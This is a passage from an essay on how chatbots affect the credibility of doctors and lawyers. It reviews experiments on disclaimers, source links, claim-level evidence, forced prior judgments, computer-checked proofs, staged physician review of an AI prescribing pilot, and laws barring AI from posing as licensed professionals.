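Suppose two doctors are each right 85% of the time, but prejudice makes a patient think one of them is right only 75% of the time. The patient correctly rates a chatbot at 80%, and the chatbot's errors are independent of the doctors'.

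| Patient's confidence in the doctor's answer (%) | Doctor she rates correctly | Doctor she underrates |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking the chatbot | 85 | 75 |
| If the chatbot disagrees | 59 | 43 |
| If the chatbot agrees | 96 | 92 |
| Average over all questions | 85 | 78 |

When the chatbot's answer contradicts the doctors' advice, the gap between the doctors grows from 10 points to 16. More importantly, the patient still believes one doctor over the chatbot but not the other, solely because of her prejudice. Before she had a chatbot, she might have followed the advice of both.

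Yet the underrated doctor also gains more when the chatbot agrees, and it does so more often than the patient expects, so the doctor's credibility rises on average from 75% to 78%. If the patient overrates the chatbot at 95%, the underrated doctor loses about one point on average and the other doctor about eight. Hummel likewise suggests that AI could support people whose testimony others have doubted.

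This hopeful result assumes that the patient counts the chatbot's agreement in the doctor's favour, but a prejudiced patient may not, because prejudice in Fricker's sense resists contrary evidence. If she lowers her opinion of the underrated doctor when a correctly rated chatbot disagrees, but ignores the chatbot when it agrees, her average confidence in the doctor falls from 75% to about 66%. Whether chatbots widen or narrow such gaps therefore depends on how prejudiced people respond to agreement.

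No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. The closest studies measured the penalty professionals face for using AI themselves, and their results conflict. Among engineers, the penalty was larger for women and older workers, but among doctors this difference was not clear. Zhang and colleagues note that software for detecting AI text often misclassifies non-native speakers' writing as machine-made, so a scholar writing in a second language could lose credit for her own work. This loss of credibility would be unequal, but it would result from a false accusation rather than a chatbot's competing answer.

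A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show participants the same advice from doctors who differ only in name, accent or photograph, and randomly assign whether a chatbot agrees or disagrees with it. They would then compare how much trust in each doctor changed in each case. To separate unfair losses of trust from reasonable ones, they would also have to tell participants how accurate the chatbot and each doctor were.

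### Error, harm and injustice

People who say that chatbots "undermine" professionals may mean any of three things. A patient makes an error if she gives the professional less credibility than his reliability warrants. He suffers harm if the loss leaves him worse off, for instance with fewer patients or less influence over a treatment. He suffers testimonial injustice, in Fricker's sense, if prejudice causes the deficit. These verdicts can come apart:

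| Case | Error | Harm to the professional | Testimonial injustice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient relies on a chatbot that really is more accurate on her questions, and her doctor loses income | No | Yes | No |
| A patient gives ChatGPT only some of the facts and stops trusting the psychiatrist who knows them all | Yes | Yes | Only if prejudice contributed |
| A client believes a chatbot over a lawyer whose accent he looks down on, but would have believed her colleague | Yes | Yes | Yes |
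| Clients avoid a young lawyer out of prejudice until she has too little practice to be as good as her rivals | At first | Yes | Yes |

An error can also be harmless, as when a patient wrongly doubts her doctor but takes the medicine anyway. And a harm can deserve a remedy even when it isn't an injustice. Through an honest mistake, the psychiatrist may have lost a patient and the patient may have lost good treatment.

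The young lawyer's case follows *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* (2025), which draws on research into labour market discrimination to describe how giving people too little credibility can make them less reliable. Chatbots could speed this up if clients used them instead of the junior lawyers they already distrusted, while still paying for senior ones. A later comparison might find that the chatbot was more reliable than those juniors. Clients would then be right to prefer it, but their earlier prejudice would be part of the reason the juniors were less reliable.

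## Which remedies bring trust closer to accuracy

If a chatbot's mistake makes a patient stop believing a good doctor, the patient and the doctor would both be better off if the patient could recognize the mistake. A remedy should therefore make users accept fewer wrong answers but no fewer right ones. Lowering trust in all answers isn't enough, because users of an accurate chatbot would then reject more right answers than wrong ones.

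A remedy can also change what users think without changing what they do. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate three steps: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it or not. Most of the 18 studies they tabulate measured reliance, but few measured suspicion.

### Warnings

The simplest remedy is a short disclaimer. In January 2026, ChatGPT's read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *AI talking science*. They showed 508 German adults a conversation in which a fictional chatbot explained nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

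The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Excluding the 55% of participants who failed a question about the disclaimer did not change this result. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the disclaimer did.

The sunscreen information was correct, so an effective disclaimer would only have made people doubt something true. Other experiments have used wrong answers. In one that Blanchard and colleagues review, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not significantly affect whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not protect them from specific false claims.

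*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reported more favourable results. In the experiment, 400 Americans answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often deliberately wrong, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw the words the model had given a low probability highlighted in red. A third group saw reasoning that supported an answer but had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

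| | Right advice followed (%) | Wrong advice followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66 | 56 |
| With a disclaimer | 71 | 44 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52 | 38 |
| With the answer only implied | 58 | 37 |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer made people significantly more selective about following advice, and it took them hardly any extra time. But each group answered only about 200 of these questions. This was also the only significant improvement among the twelve comparisons of selectivity the researchers made across both tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer had no clear benefit on the jar task. Users may also learn to ignore a warning they see under every answer, and these participants saw it only four times.

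Highlighting and implied answers reduced reliance on wrong advice more, but they seem to have reduced reliance on right advice too. Taking the table at face value, highlighting reduced reliance on wrong advice by 18 points and on right advice by 14. Even if every rejected error had left the user with a right answer, highlighting would improve accuracy only when the chatbot was right in fewer than 56% of disagreements (18/32). Implied answers also took the most time. In the jar task, participants spent nearly twice as long on them as on ordinary advice, relative to the time they took on their first attempt.

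More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling users where an AI system tended to fail helped them catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Wording that matches the model's confidence could also help, but *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors of up to 44% in the confidence that five commercial models expressed.

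### Links and visible contradictions

Links to sources give users a way to check a chatbot's answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) tested the effect of links on 308 Americans, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance using ChatGPT and the search chatbot Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. Each question had two possible answers, so participants who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one.

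| Theta's response | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Minutes per right answer | Minutes per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Answer and links | 73.4 | 68.2 | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 | 1.30 | 1.44 |

When answers came without links or an explanation, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Links made participants accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, with or without an explanation. They also added between 11 and 30 seconds per question. Participants spent most of the extra time on wrong answers, perhaps because they had found a conflict and were trying to resolve it.

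When the response included an explanation, as chatbots' answers usually do, links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by six points instead of ten. If people accepted answers at the rates in the table, removing the explanations and keeping the links would help only if the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time. With a 90% accurate chatbot, users would get 69% of these questions right with links alone and 74% with links and explanations. They would get 90% right by accepting every answer, though people would probably reject fewer answers than the table suggests if the chatbot was usually right.

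Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. Clicking roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. Some of this difference may reflect other differences between people who click and people who don't. But 63% of those who clicked still gave Theta's wrong answer, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

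Links in everyday use are often worse. Fan and colleagues found that many don't support the claims attached to them. A bad link may do harm, because links reassure people who never open them. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so something else about the three questions may explain the difference. None of the right answers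 had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer because its explanation contained a harmless slip. Software could highlight contradictions for users, but this wouldn't help with wrong answers whose explanations are consistent.

### Evidence for each claim

A link to a fifteen-page paper leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits an answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. In a test, 26 NASA scientists and engineers had about 20 minutes to correct each of two AI-written drafts about papers on missions to Mars. They used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary links to the source text for the other.

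PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they edited the drafts no more than before. They also rated PaperTrail less usable than ordinary links (4.48 versus 5.05). More than half complained that they had too little time, and several complained of slow responses.

The study doesn't show how many errors they accepted, because it measured reliance by how little of the draft they changed:

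$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{words in the longer version}}$$

The score measures how much of a draft is left unchanged, so someone who replaces 25 words of a 100-word draft scores 0.75. An editor who corrects the only false number scores 0.99, while one who rewrites every sentence but keeps that number scores close to zero. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, so PaperTrail users may have corrected more or fewer errors with about the same amount of editing. The result does show that lower trust does not necessarily make people edit a text more.

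Explanations can also point to evidence in the question itself. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced trivia players and 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On bonus questions, each human team agreed on a guess, saw two AI teammates' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer. The teams' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AI teammates' answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

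Teams abandoned wrong guesses 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. The explanations were not randomly assigned, so the systems that cited clues may simply have been better at the questions. But citing evidence was the only feature that ranked among the six best predictors both of whether an AI answer was right and of whether players chose it. Players otherwise tended to rely on surface features such as quotation marks, although a sound grasp of the question was a better sign of a right answer.

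Teams in the tournaments had very low error rates by the usual measures. They gave up a right guess for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right one. These figures leave out much of what would ordinarily count as overreliance. On about half the questions, teams had no guess or weren't confident in it, and then they took an AI answer 96.3% of the time. About a quarter of the AI answers in those cases were wrong, but the 1.7% figure excludes them because the teams had no right guess to give up.

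### Thinking before seeing the answer

The quiz teams had to commit themselves before seeing any AI answer. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts the habit of accepting whatever appears. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that these steps reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But in an experiment with 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Such people also accepted more of the chatbot's errors in Shaw and Nave's experiments, so forcing steps may not help the users who most need them.

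Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues also answered alone first. Those given ordinary advice still switched to it in 56% of cases where it was wrong and differed from their own answer. Committing to an answer can also make people cling to it. When a quiz team's first guess was wrong and one of its two AI teammates agreed with it, the team rejected the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

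Such steps also take effort, and according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the versions that reduced overreliance most in earlier research were often the ones people found most frustrating. *Who Does What?* cites findings that forcing steps can make automation bias worse. A lighter approach is to ask users questions about an answer after showing it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which questions designed to make users reason about a chatbot's answer helped them recognise flawed claims.

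Making people think before they see the AI's answer is harder to justify when the AI is better than they are. In a randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But they did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Thinking first leaves the patient worse off if the doctor's own opinion leads him to reject the AI's correct diagnosis.

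People can learn from experience when to rely on a model if they get quick feedback, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that ordinary users rarely do. Most of these remedies leave the judgment to the user and help most when answers are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

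### Proofs that a computer can check

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that trust in AI should rest on properties people can verify, including demonstrated competence and testable claims. Mathematics is the clearest example, because a program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it.

The author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might write the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). If the author writes 2(m − n) by mistake, the kernel rejects the step, however convincing the surrounding prose. Readers can run the check themselves even if they can't follow the proof, so the check turns what Goldman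 calls an esoteric claim into one that a novice can verify.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45%, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Readers can trust those theorems without knowing anything about the model, but they need a mathematician to read the arguments in the other 400 or so. Three in 722 is not the error rate of the unchecked papers, because it counts only the mistakes found within a day.

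A proof checker can catch a sign error, but it can't check whether the formal theorem matches its English summary. If the author's definition of a prime number accidentally includes 1, the checker will accept a valid proof about the wrong set of numbers. A person still has to read the definitions and the final statement, though this usually takes far less work than reading the proof.

A checked proof does very well by the test used for the other remedies, because the reader accepts no invalid proofs and rejects no valid ones. Her judgment would get worse only if she began to dismiss correct papers because they had no code. But a kernel can't check the answers to most of what people ask chatbots, such as whether a rash is eczema or whether a judge will find a landlord's conduct unreasonable.

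### Supervision that loosens in stages

When nobody can prove an answer right, a company can still show how often its system has been right before. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then check a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

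Because the scope is narrow, a record of 500 acne prescriptions is good evidence about the next one, unlike a chatbot's record on medical questions in general. This holds only if the patients are similar and the company doesn't change the model.

How good the evidence is depends on the numbers. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with a share p of patients, and the physician finds none among the first n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

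$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the AI makes no serious errors with 100 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. An AI that makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in a thousand has a 61% chance of making none in 500 patients. The weekly samples have to catch these rarer mistakes, but they cover only some of the patients.

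This assumes that the physician notices every mistake. If the physician catches only half the serious errors, the AI could have a clean record over 100 patients and still make serious errors in about 6% of cases. A physician who has already seen the AI's choice may also be too ready to approve it. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Physicians could guard against this by choosing a treatment for some patients before they see the AI's choice.

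Under staged supervision, a physician checks the prescriptions so that patients don't have to judge whether they are right. For the first 100, the physician catches errors before they reach the patient. For the next 400, the physician may find an error only after the patient has begun treatment, which is easier to accept for a skin cream than for a blood thinner.

### Laws on posing as a licensed professional

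A physician's review should raise patients' trust only if a real physician did it. California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, extends the state's existing bans on falsely claiming a health care licence to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bars AI systems from using terms, letters or phrases that imply a licensed human is giving the advice or care. Signing a chatbot's advice "Dr. Lee, M.D." would break the law, but giving the same advice unsigned would not. The boards that license health professionals can enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. It is unclear whether any board has yet penalised an AI company under it.

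Illinois went further in August 2025 by restricting the service as well as the title, though only for mental health. It barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

Regulators have also used older laws against deceptive advertising. DoNotPay sold its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. In February 2025, the commission's final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. AB 489 covers only health professions, so it would not have applied to this case.

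A false title can raise trust modestly. In a second experiment, Greussing and colleagues gave 1,059 Germans the same sunscreen information from either a chatbot or a scientist. Participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's 5.11. But in the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, ChatGPT's text raised trust by more than twice as much as a physician's name did, and a ban on false titles does nothing about the effect of the text.

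Banning chatbots from claiming false titles such as "doctor" would not help users tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, because a false title makes both more credible. The ban's main benefit is to keep real doctors' titles from losing their value as a sign of expertise, which can happen to polished writing.

Liability for wrong answers deals with the errors more directly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the airline argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's misleading information anyway, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The chatbot had not posed as a licensed professional, so a law like AB 489 would not have helped the customer.
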